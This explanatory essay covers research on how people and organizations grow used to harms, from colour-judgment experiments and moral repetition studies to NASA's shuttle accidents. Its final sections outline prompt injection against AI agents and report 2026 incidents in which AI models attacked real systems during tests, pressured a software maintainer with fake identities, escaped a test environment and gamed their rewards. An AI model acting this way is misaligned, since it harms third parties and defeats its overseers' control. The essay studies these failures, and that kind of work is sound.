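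The seventh study comes closest to moral judgment. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. In a harmless one, participants would list the cities they would most like to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would be given a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause it, and in an unethical one, they would lick frozen human faeces. As unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 percent, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

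Study 5 is the relevant experiment for a harm that is becoming more common. Blue dots made up 6 percent of the first 200 trials, rose in steps to 50 percent by trial 351, and stayed there until trial 1,000. Students became less likely to call dots of intermediate color blue. If people treat harms in the same way, those who hear of many serious incidents will become less likely to count marginal ones as harmful.

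Levari and colleagues tested the effect of instances becoming more common only with coloured dots, and 22 students are a small sample for a broad conclusion. They did not run this version with faces or research proposals. Blue dots also never exceeded half of the total in Study 5, which leaves open what happens when instances of a category become the majority.

The closest later test concerns body size. In 2022, Sean Devine and colleagues showed 419 young women computer-generated images of women's bodies and found that participants judged more of the in-between bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, an organization that replicates published psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 women and found no significant effect, although the estimate was in the same direction. It attributed the failure mainly to the design, which included few bodies of ambiguous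 size, and Devine agreed that these sizes were under-sampled. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but there is now little firm evidence for the effect outside judgments of colour.

Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, adapted the ethics-board procedure to descriptions of behaviour. As clear symptoms of mental illness became rare, 138 students grew slightly more willing to classify other descriptions, such as having few social contacts, as signs of illness. The sample was barely large enough to detect this effect. The researchers did not test whether making severe symptoms more common would narrow the category, which they called an important question for a future study.

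### Why the shift can reverse

Parducci's rule can explain why people call more dots blue when blue dots become rare. In a simple example, colours run from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), range and rank each have a weight of 0.5, and people call a dot blue if it scores above 0.5. When the dots are spread evenly, dot 45 scores 0.45 and counts as purple. When only 6 percent of dots come from the blue half, the same dot is bluer than about 85 percent of the others, so its score rises to 0.65 and people call it blue.

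In 2022, Levari tested this explanation by extending the range of the shrinking category so that the intermediate stimuli kept their relative position. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), report that this reduced or eliminated the effect. Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025), replicated the colour shift twice and found that its size and timing fitted both Parducci's rule and a competing account, criterion-setting theory, which describes how people adjust their threshold for saying yes. Context also changed how similar colours seemed to each other when nobody had to name a category, so the shift seems to involve more than how people use the word "blue".

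Research on visual search poses a more serious challenge, because people looking for a target usually become *less* willing to identify one when targets are rare. In a simulated airport security check, for example, participants missed far more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 2 percent. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the difference depended on whether people learned if their answers were right. They repeated the dot experiment online, giving each participant feedback after every answer in one part and none in the other. When the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent, participants widened their idea of blue if they got no feedback, as in the original study, but narrowed it if they did.

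The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer no, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say yes less often. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that rarity did not widen the category for people who had already done the part with feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found the same reversal when people searched for a T among Ls. When Ts were rare, people missed more of them if they had feedback, and saw more that weren't there if they didn't.

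Most people who read about harms in the news don't get feedback on each judgment they make, so the original experiments may match their situation more closely. Radiologists and baggage screeners may get some feedback, but Lyu and colleagues note that complete and immediate feedback is often impossible in real work, and that nobody knows how people respond when it is delayed or partial.

Albrecht and Spektor question whether the effect is universal. They point out that an increase in thin bodies shifted judgments of body size among women but not among young men, although the study they cite did find a shift among the men for muscular bodies. They suspect that social expectations influence where the effect appears. They also trained a small neural network to classify numbers as high or low and tested it on sequences in which high numbers had become rare. The network favoured the more common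 category, the opposite of what Levari's students did. Its training rewarded correct answers, so its bias resembles that of people who receive feedback.

Age may matter too. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues found a smaller effect in older adults than in younger ones, for both colours and ethical judgments. In their model, part of the gap came from older participants' tendency to repeat their previous answer. An estimate based on Harvard students may therefore be too high for the general public.

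### Concept creep

Outside the laboratory, many categories of harm have widened over the past few decades. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam called this *concept creep*, with examples including abuse, bullying, trauma, addiction and prejudice. Levari and colleagues add that Webster's dictionary defined aggression in 1960 as "an unprovoked attack or invasion", whereas some people now apply the word to asking someone where they are from. They do not judge whether such changes are good or bad, and note that some people see them as political correctness and others as social awakening.

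Prevalence-induced concept change is one possible explanation. If violent attacks become rare, milder behaviour stands out more and people may begin to call it aggression. They may then conclude that aggression is as common as ever, even though violent attacks have declined. This could help explain why people who work to reduce a social problem often fail to notice their success.

An experiment lasting a few hundred trials cannot establish the cause of a change in language that took decades. The categories Haslam studied have expanded to new kinds of behaviour as well as milder ones; bullying, for example, came to include online messages. Campaigns, laws and medical definitions can widen a category whether the underlying harm is falling or rising. Concept creep therefore describes a historical trend and does not by itself predict that a category will narrow if the harm returns.

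### Predictions for a growing harm

Under the range-frequency rule, growth has different effects depending on what grows. The table applies the rule, with a weight of 0.5, to a new incident of severity 5.

| Change in what people remember | Remembered severities | Position in range | Share milder | Judged severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 2, 2, 3, 9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Twice as many incidents, same mix | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 9, 9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
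| Mostly severe incidents | 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| One far worse incident | 1, 2, 2, 3, 25 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Every incident twice as severe | 2, 4, 4, 6, 18 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

An increase in the number of incidents does not by itself change the judgments, because the rule uses shares of incidents rather than totals. A single catastrophe makes every lesser incident seem milder. If every incident doubles in severity, including the new one, the judgments stay the same. An incident of severity 10 then scores 0.65, as an incident of severity 5 did before. People would notice no deterioration if they had forgotten the earlier incidents.

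Under this rule, as in the card experiment, a middling event can seem milder even as the average judgment rises. Parducci's formula for the average gives the remembered incidents a score of 0.40 at the starting point and about 0.58 when most are severe. A person could therefore dismiss an incident that would once have seemed serious and still find the news as a whole more alarming.

Helson's theory, like the moving baseline for temperature, predicts that once severity stops rising, the average rises to the current level and the typical incident no longer seems unusual.

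Prevalence-induced concept change affects which events people count. In the example with numbered colours, when only 6 percent of the dots come from the blue half, the boundary moves down to about 35 and people call roughly 35 percent of the dots blue. When the true share rises to 50 percent, they call 50 percent blue, so an eightfold increase would look like an increase of less than half. The weight and threshold are arbitrary, and real errors could be much smaller. Still, anyone who tracks a growing harm by asking people how often they encounter it risks underestimating its growth.

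This prediction should reverse when people get reliable feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people are typically more willing to say a target is present when targets are common. An inspector who quickly learns which warnings were genuine might therefore flag more borderline cases when real faults become more common. If changing values or new laws are also widening the definition of an incident, recorded incidents could rise faster than the harm.

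## How repeated reports of wrongdoing weaken anger

An act of wrongdoing can come to seem milder even if people never hear of a worse one. In experiments, people condemn an act slightly less if they have read the same description of it before, which psychologists call the *moral repetition effect*. The leading explanation is *desensitization*, in which repeated exposure weakens people's emotional response, so they feel less anger and judge the act less harshly. The effect is usually one to three points on a 100-point scale. The experiments also repeat a single story, whereas most recurring harms consist of many separate events.

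### Anger and judgment

In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reported seven experiments with 3,301 people of 55 nationalities. Participants read descriptions of some wrongdoings and later rated them along with others they had not seen. The acts included sharing fake news, business misconduct and everyday offences. Participants rated the acts they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment than the new ones.

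Two findings suggest that people judge familiar wrongdoings less harshly because they feel less strongly about them. Familiar wrongdoings provoked less negative feeling, and people with weaker feelings judged less harshly. When Effron told participants to judge by reason instead of emotion, familiarity no longer made their judgments less harsh. The first finding is a correlation, which could also arise if people calm down after deciding that the act was not so bad. The second is better evidence because Effron changed how people made the judgment. But an instruction to use reason may also make people more careful or consistent, so the result does not prove that weaker anger alone explains the effect.

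### Two weeks of text messages

In the laboratory, minutes passed between readings, whereas people who follow the news have hours or days for their anger to recover. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, therefore ran the experiment by text message. For 15 days, they sent American participants five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. Participants earned five cents for each reply saying how interesting they found the headline, which gave them a reason to read it.

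The study focused on eight of these headlines, all false. Participants saw each one 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, including once in a final survey on day 16. In that survey, 607 people rated how unethical the wrongdoing was in the eight repeated headlines and in eight new ones. They gave the repeated wrongdoings an average of 79.40 out of 100 and the new ones 80.85. The effect was about half as large as in Effron's laboratory experiments with similar headlines. Only three participants guessed that the study was about exposure and moral judgment, so few can have been trying to give the expected answer.

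The researchers estimated that reduced anger accounted for 0.97 points of the difference, or about two thirds. Another 0.25 points came from repeated wrongdoings seeming less unusual. These figures have the same weakness as Effron's correlation because the researchers measured anger but did not control it.

Pillai and colleagues also wanted to resolve a puzzle about the number of exposures. In one of Effron's experiments, judgments softened between the first and second reading but not between the second and the sixth. With a wider range of exposures, they found that judgments did keep softening, but more and more slowly:

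score = 80.82 − 0.80 × ln(number of views)

Each doubling of the number of views lowers the score by 0.55 points, so sixteen views lower it by 2.2 points compared with one. If the curve continued beyond the tested range, a drop of 10 points would take about 268,000 views. Repetition of this kind can weaken condemnation but is very unlikely to turn it into approval.

The same repetition made the false headlines more believable, an example of what psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. On a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", repeated headlines averaged 51.12 and new ones 47.33. Greater belief may have added to the moral repetition effect, accounting for a further 0.08 points of leniency, though one might expect people to get angrier about a wrongdoing once they believe it happened. Pillai and colleagues speculate that people look for excuses for wrongs they think are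 real so that they can go on seeing the world as just. The evidence that belief increases leniency is slight, because belief had no significant link with moral judgment after the researchers controlled for anger and unusualness.

### When many sources report the same wrongdoing

The headlines in the texting experiment named no news source. A real scandal often reaches people through several outlets and acquaintances, which suggests that others take it seriously. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, studied this *infamy inference*, the conclusion that a wrongdoing must be serious because many sources are reporting it. They ran five experiments with 3,939 people, who rated corporate wrongdoings that they had or had not repeatedly seen from three sources. In their theory, repetition has two opposing effects on condemnation:

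change in condemnation = (change in anger × weight of anger) + (change in perceived infamy × weight of infamy)

In a hypothetical example, repetition lowers anger by 4 points, and each point of anger adds half a point of condemnation, so condemnation falls by 2 points. If repetition also raises perceived infamy by 5 points, and each of those adds 0.2 points of condemnation, the net fall is only 1 point. Infamy would have to rise by more than 10 points for condemnation to increase overall. The full model also has a third term for how unusual the act seems.

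Desensitization had a stronger effect than infamy when the sign of infamy was modest. In one supplementary experiment, 1,003 British participants saw headlines about each wrongdoing from different news outlets, and repetition lowered their ratings by 1.87 points. In another, 807 people saw an identical headline from different social media users, and the drop was 3.09 points. When Brady and Effron told participants that each repeated wrongdoing had drawn more than a million negative reactions, people still reacted less emotionally to the repeated wrongdoings but no longer judged them more leniently. The effects of desensitization and infamy appear to have cancelled each other out, so even this very strong sign of infamy did not produce a net rise in condemnation.

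It is less clear whether a few extra sources make any difference. In comparable earlier experiments that gave no information about sources, the drop was 3.11 points, almost the same as when the sources were different social media users. Brady and Effron found a smaller average effect in their multiple-source experiments than in the earlier ones, but the difference barely reached statistical significance. Participants in the earlier experiments also knew in advance that the news was fake, which could have affected their ratings.

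The two processes may be less separate than the formula implies. In *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, 237 Japanese students rated their outrage at offences such as wearing everyday clothes to a wedding, and estimated how many of their fellow citizens would condemn the offender. The researchers concluded that people feel stronger punitive emotions when they think others share their condemnation. If so, infamy could restore some of the anger that people lose through repetition.

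Repetition made people more lenient even when they imagined that others would see their judgments. Brady and Effron asked some participants in the social media experiment to imagine that their ratings would be public, expecting this to make them less lenient towards familiar wrongdoings. Repetition lowered these participants' ratings by 3.92 points, compared with 2.25 points for those whose ratings were private. The difference was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, though it fell just short of statistical significance.

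### Replications and the size of the effect

Other research groups have also found that repetition softens moral judgment. In *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) retested a finding by Effron and Raj (2019), in *Misinformation and Morality*, that people consider it less unethical to publish and share a fake-news headline if they have seen it before. They used a larger and more recent set of false headlines and found a clear effect in the same direction. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. They also tested whether asking people to judge a headline's accuracy changes the effect, but the evidence was insufficient to tell.

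This replication is about the ethics of spreading a false story, not of committing the act the story describes, so it supports the general claim about repetition more directly than it supports the specific results on corporate misconduct.

*True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the effect to flattering stereotypes, such as "Italians are family-oriented". Participants saw 20 stereotypes for two seconds each. The researchers then explained how stereotypes can do harm and asked 90 of the participants how wrong it would be to apply each one to a new member of the group. They rated the familiar stereotypes as slightly less wrong to apply. The evidence was weak, however, because the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the effect was real as if there was none.

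| Study | What people saw again | People | New items | Repeated items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron, two experiments | Headlines with no source | 1,261 | – | – | −3.1 |
| Pillai and colleagues | Headlines texted over 15 days | 607 | 80.9 | 79.4 | −1.4 |
| Brady and Effron | Headlines from different news outlets | 1,003 | 70.5 | 68.7 | −1.9 |
| Brady and Effron | A headline from different social media users | 807 | 75.7 | 72.6 | −3.1 |
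| Mattavelli and colleagues | Flattering stereotypes | 90 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |

All these scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more wrong. In the texting experiment, what the company had done affected the scores far more than how often people had read about it. The standard deviation between headlines was about 11 points, eight times the effect of repetition.

Pillai and colleagues argue that even a small shift could matter across the millions of people who read about the latest viral scandal. A drop of one or two points could stop some readers from complaining, boycotting a company or signing a petition if many are close to the point at which they would act, but it will change very little if most are well above or below that point. The experiments measured ratings of wrongness and deserved punishment, so they cannot show whether the shift changes what people do.

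### Does common behaviour seem more acceptable?

People may also judge a familiar wrongdoing less harshly because they think it is common. Someone who keeps hearing a story about bribery may mistake its familiarity for evidence that bribery is widespread, and conclude that bribery cannot be so bad. Effron found mixed support for this explanation, and in the texting experiment it accounted for less of the effect than anger did. It still matters for recurring harms, because a series of separate bribery cases gives people a better reason to think bribery is common than one case repeated many times.

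In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) report nine experiments that simulated social interaction and varied how often people acted selfishly or altruistically. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common. In computer simulations of a population that judged behaviour this way, norms stayed stable for long periods and then changed suddenly.

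The pattern also appears in surveys. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries about eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes. The more common people thought a behaviour was, the more justified they tended to find it. But those who see nothing wrong with cheating on taxes may assume that everyone does it, so the survey can't show which belief came first.

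Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, found that people's use of the word "normal" mixes what is common with what is good. They asked separate groups about the average, ideal and normal amounts of 20 things. People put the average amount of television watched at four hours a day, for example, and the normal amount at about three. For 14 of the 20 things, the normal amount was between the average and the ideal. In their statistical model, the average influenced the normal amount about twice as much as the ideal did. If the relationship across these 20 things also held over time, doubling the average without changing the ideal would raise the normal amount by only 62 percent. A harm that everyone considers bad could therefore become common faster than it comes to seem normal.

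Bear and Knobe say there is limited evidence that seeing something as normal leads people to see it as morally acceptable, and most of the evidence they cite comes from children. In one study, children who heard that members of a group always ate orange berries concluded that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind.

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 adult participants. In the five main studies, people rated a behaviour, learned that either 20 or 80 percent of those in the situation were doing it, and rated it again. Hearing that a bad behaviour was common made them think that others approved of it more, by 0.81 standard deviations, and would consider it more moral, by 0.47. Their own moral judgment barely changed, moving by 0.007.

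The average change combines different results for different kinds of behaviour. People became slightly more accepting of unfair acts, such as cheating on a test, and of breaches of convention, such as talking in a library. But they judged harmful acts, such as stealing a colleague's lunch or spreading a nasty rumour, more harshly the second time, whether the acts were common or rare. This difference may explain why Lindstrom and colleagues found a clearer effect, because selfishness in an experimental interaction is closer to unfairness than to harm.

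By the same reasoning, people might become more forgiving of lawyers who fail to check a chatbot's citations as more lawyers do it, but not of a company whose driverless car injures someone. This is a guess based on short stories about lunches and exams. The gap between what people think and what they believe others think could matter more, because people who still object to a common harm may see little point in speaking up if they think everyone else has accepted it.

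### From one story to many different events

Most AI failures are separate events. For example, one lawyer cites court cases that an AI invented, and months later another lawyer does the same in a different court. The moral repetition effect predicts that people who keep reading about the first incident will judge that lawyer slightly less harshly, but it doesn't directly predict how they will judge the second lawyer.

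Writers on the subject don't always distinguish repeated reports of one wrongdoing from reports of many different wrongdoings. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of moral behaviour online, states that overexposure to moral transgressions can numb observers, citing the finding that people judge a transgression less harshly after repeatedly seeing the same information about it. Pillai and colleagues were more careful, predicting that different descriptions of one wrongdoing would have a similar effect but saying that this still needed testing. Brady and Effron's experiments with several news outlets partly address the gap in evidence, but every headline about a given wrongdoing still referred to the same event.

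The texting experiment offers some evidence about whether reports of one event numb people to different events. By the final survey, the researchers had sent each participant 75 texts about corporate wrongdoing. New headlines still scored higher than repeated ones, so at least part of the numbing was specific to the stories people had already read. A more general numbing may also have occurred, but the researchers could not have detected it without a comparison group that received texts about something else.

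In the first experiment of *Reluctance to Downplay*, 1,168 participants read about two different cases, the sexual misconduct of Louis CK and that of Harvey Weinstein, in random order. They then rated how much each man should be punished on a scale from 0 to 10. Both men received higher ratings when their case came second. Louis CK's rating was 4.92 when his case came first and 5.49 when it came second, while Weinstein's was 7.57 and 7.85. Outrage at Louis CK was also higher when his case came second (6.53, compared with 5.94), but outrage at Weinstein barely differed.

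On a 100-point scale, those increases in punishment would be 5.7 points for Louis CK and 2.8 for Weinstein. The Louis CK increase is larger than any of the drops from repetition in the table, and the Weinstein increase is within the range of those drops. But reactions to two notorious cases read one after the other are little evidence of how people react to the fiftieth case in three years.

Real events provide some evidence about behaviour, though not about condemnation. *Mass Shootings, Community Mobility, and the Relocation of Economic Activity* (2025) compared how people's movements changed after mass shootings in American counties with high and low homicide rates. Over time, the effect grew stronger in places that had previously been safer. The researchers had expected a larger effect there, partly because residents would be less used to violent crime. However, safer counties differ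 from violent ones in other ways, and people who keep going to the same shops after a shooting may be just as angry about it.

Repeated wrongdoing could also fail to increase condemnation for a reason unrelated to anger. *Scandal-ridden campaigns* hypothesizes that voters struggle to take in the details when a politician faces many scandals, so they may think no worse of that politician than of one with a single scandal. If the same is true of companies, a firm with 20 reported failures might not look much worse than a firm with one, even to people who find each failure outrageous.

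*Algorithmic Habituation* applies the idea of desensitization to AI. It proposes that people who regularly use AI systems become less sensitive to bias and errors in the systems' output. The theory concerns users' own experience with the technology, and reading about other people's accidents may have a different effect.

Researchers could test the effect of repeated reports directly by sending one group reports of 20 separate AI failures and another group 20 unrelated stories, then asking both groups how angry they feel about a new failure. They would need to ask about anger at the company as well as the incident, because someone who has read 20 reports of lawyers filing citations invented by a chatbot may feel little anger at the latest lawyer but a good deal at the firm that still sells the chatbot.

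## How organizations come to accept their own warning signs

The people who run a risky system can also get used to its faults, and they can write that tolerance into the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standards. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. AI developers faced a comparable problem in 2026, when their models attacked real computer systems during tests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI responded with stricter rules, although Anthropic had already described the faults behind its incidents in its own documents, which looks like acceptance.

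### How damaged seals became normal

In Vaughan's account, NASA went through the same sequence several times. Engineers found a fault the design did not allow for, analysed it and judged it tolerable. After the next launch succeeded, they expected the fault and compared any further damage with earlier damage instead of with the original design. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

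The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected the gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure instead of tightening. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". Thiokol did not believe the gap would cause serious trouble, and the basic design did not change.

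| Flight | Damage that inspectors found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had burned 1.3 mm off a primary ring | No mention in the review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | NASA accepted further erosion, up to a calculated maximum of 2.3 mm |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed several primary rings, and a backup ring showed the effects of heat for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
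| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed; its backup had lost 0.8 mm | NASA imposed a formal hold on launches, then waived it for each flight |

A jet of gas could burn away at most 2.3 millimetres of an O-ring, according to a calculation. In the laboratory, a ring with 2.4 millimetres missing still sealed. NASA took this margin of about 5 percent as grounds to keep flying, although the original design had allowed for no damage.

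The ring that failed in April 1985, in the joint between the booster and its nozzle, eroded almost twice as much as the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, blamed a faulty leak test of that joint. He still trusted the calculation for the joints between the booster's segments, one of which later failed on Challenger. At the Commission's hearings, the astronaut Sally Ride suggested that the failed prediction for one kind of joint should have cast doubt on the prediction for the other.

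Under NASA's rules, the hold applied until engineers solved the problem or showed it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it six times in a row. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although its engineers were still working on a fix. When the Commission's chairman asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's last launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error.

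One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check that the rings were sealing. At higher pressure, the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas later came through the holes. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 percent, and then to 88 percent. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission that they had known about this side effect but accepted it because the higher pressure gave a more reliable test.

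On the night before Challenger's launch, managers and engineers discussed whether the cold would affect the O-rings. They compared the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, because they had left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission counted three incidents of damage in 20 flights at 19 °C or warmer, but all four flights at 17 °C or colder had damage. When Challenger launched, the joint was at about −1 °C.

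### Why the reviews did not stop the launches

The English bird managers in the study by Jones, Turvey and Papworth may have kept a steady baseline because they had good records. NASA's engineers also kept good records, measuring the burnt rings and filing reports on most of them, but reviewers then used those reports as precedents. The Commission found that reviewers gave little attention to damage "within the data base" of earlier flights. Records help keep a standard from slipping only if people compare new faults with the original requirement as well as with the last fault.

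In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that the warnings were hard to interpret as they arrived. Damaged flights alternated with undamaged ones, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some warnings seemed unlikely to recur. After the January 1985 flight, for example, Thiokol said the shuttle had experienced the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Other warnings became so frequent that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

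Schedules and budgets discouraged NASA from stopping to investigate an ambiguous problem, although it did halt flights for clear dangers such as a cracked fuel duct. Senior officials also depended on the project teams for their information. Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organization's division of work can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody is concealing it. In February 1985, Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the rings was reduced to a single chart before it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

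The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return made the next risk seem smaller. Vaughan rejected the comparison. In a passage that appears in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she argues that engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced people it was safe to fly. The testimony of Michael Weeks, who approved flying without a reliable backup seal in 1983, supports her. He recalled thinking of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

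Some of the people at Thiokol who worked most closely on the rings did not share that confidence, and they grew more alarmed even as NASA's official standard shifted. In July 1985, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of a catastrophe and loss of life if the company did not act. In October, Bob Ebeling, a manager, began a report with the word "HELP!" He later told colleagues that Thiokol should not ship any more motors until it had fixed the seals, but admitted to the Commission that he had not told "the right people".

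### Columbia and the foam

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in 2003. At launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the wing. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which there were photographs. On seven flights, including Columbia's last, it came from the same fitting near the front of the tank.

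NASA managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They classed the strikes as "in-family", meaning a problem that engineers had already seen and understood. Under NASA's definition, performance outside the permitted limits could count as in-family if it had happened before and the programme approved it.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the fitting hit one of the boosters. NASA had recorded every earlier loss it knew of from that spot as an anomaly, which required a team to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. This time, managers asked only for a report on the cause and let its deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return.

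Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the Board's findings do not independently confirm her theory. Both cases are also famous because they ended in disaster. Unexpected faults occurred on every shuttle mission, and NASA accepted many that never hurt anyone, so the accidents alone cannot show how often accepting a fault is a mistake.

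### Near misses that look like successes

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can vary the outcome while keeping the decision the same. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss, in which luck prevented a failure. Both groups rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who had failed.

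In a second set of studies, participants decided whether to take a risk with a Mars rover. Everyone saw the same data on how often it failed, but some also learned about earlier near misses. Those participants were more willing to take the risk. They knew the odds of failure as well as the others did, but the danger felt smaller to them.

A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, though often not much. If each flight has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, the chance that *n* flights in a row return safely is:

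(1 − p)ⁿ

Challenger's last flight was the programme's twenty-fifth. If one flight in 25 ended in disaster, there would still be a 38 percent chance that the first 24 all returned safely. If one in ten did, the chance would be 8 percent. A count of safe returns also leaves out the evidence from the burnt rings. The shuttle came back in April 1985, but the damage to its rings exceeded the maximum that engineers had thought possible.

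A near miss can make people either more or less cautious. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and found that people who saw their escape as a disaster that did not happen took more risks later, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

### Does the same thing happen with AI agents?

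In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on the blog Embrace The Red. The essay is about agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending an email or running a program. An agent often reads web pages and messages from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in this text, and the agent may follow them. Security specialists call this attack *prompt injection*.

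Rehberger argued that companies rely on language models' output as if it were predictable and safe, although the models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when someone is trying to mislead them. Because nothing usually goes wrong, companies relax their precautions or stop having a person check an AI agent's actions, and they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

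The software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection as long as no headline-grabbing attack had caused real economic harm. He wrote that an organization can get away with ignoring its safety rules for a long time, and that meanwhile the habit becomes part of its culture.

A lack of successful attacks is even weaker evidence of safety than a run of safe shuttle flights. Every launch put the O-rings under pressure, so every flight tested them to some extent. But an AI agent may complete a million ordinary tasks without meeting a capable attacker, and attackers can wait until the agent controls something worth stealing.

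The comparison with NASA is also weaker because Rehberger's account of how companies build their products does not show that they once had a stricter rule. NASA started with a written requirement and moved away from it, and Vaughan could follow the reasoning from one flight to the next. A company that never forbade its agents to act on strangers' text may be reckless, but it has not normalized a departure from its own standard.

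### Risks that AI developers had already accepted

The clearest admission of an outdated standard in 2026 came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. In July, it set seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network. The testers left access to the real internet open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the full extent of the models' capabilities.

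According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

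At NASA, the standard loosened as the damage grew, but an organization can also accept a much larger risk without relaxing any rule. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and kept the same rule as models became more capable, so a decision about weaker models came to cover dangers that nobody had assessed. AISI acknowledged that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

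On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests at an outside contractor. The earliest cases dated from April, and two of the organizations had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment.

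Some of what Anthropic then reported resembles the shuttle record. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the company's models. The models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in the documents it publishes with its models, but it still relied mainly on one safeguard, the set-up of the test environment, which the contractor had configured wrongly. It generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Separately, human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so some of those tasks stayed in use too long.

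An organization can publish a fault without tolerating it, and Anthropic had taken other problems seriously before July. In February it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for repair. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners.

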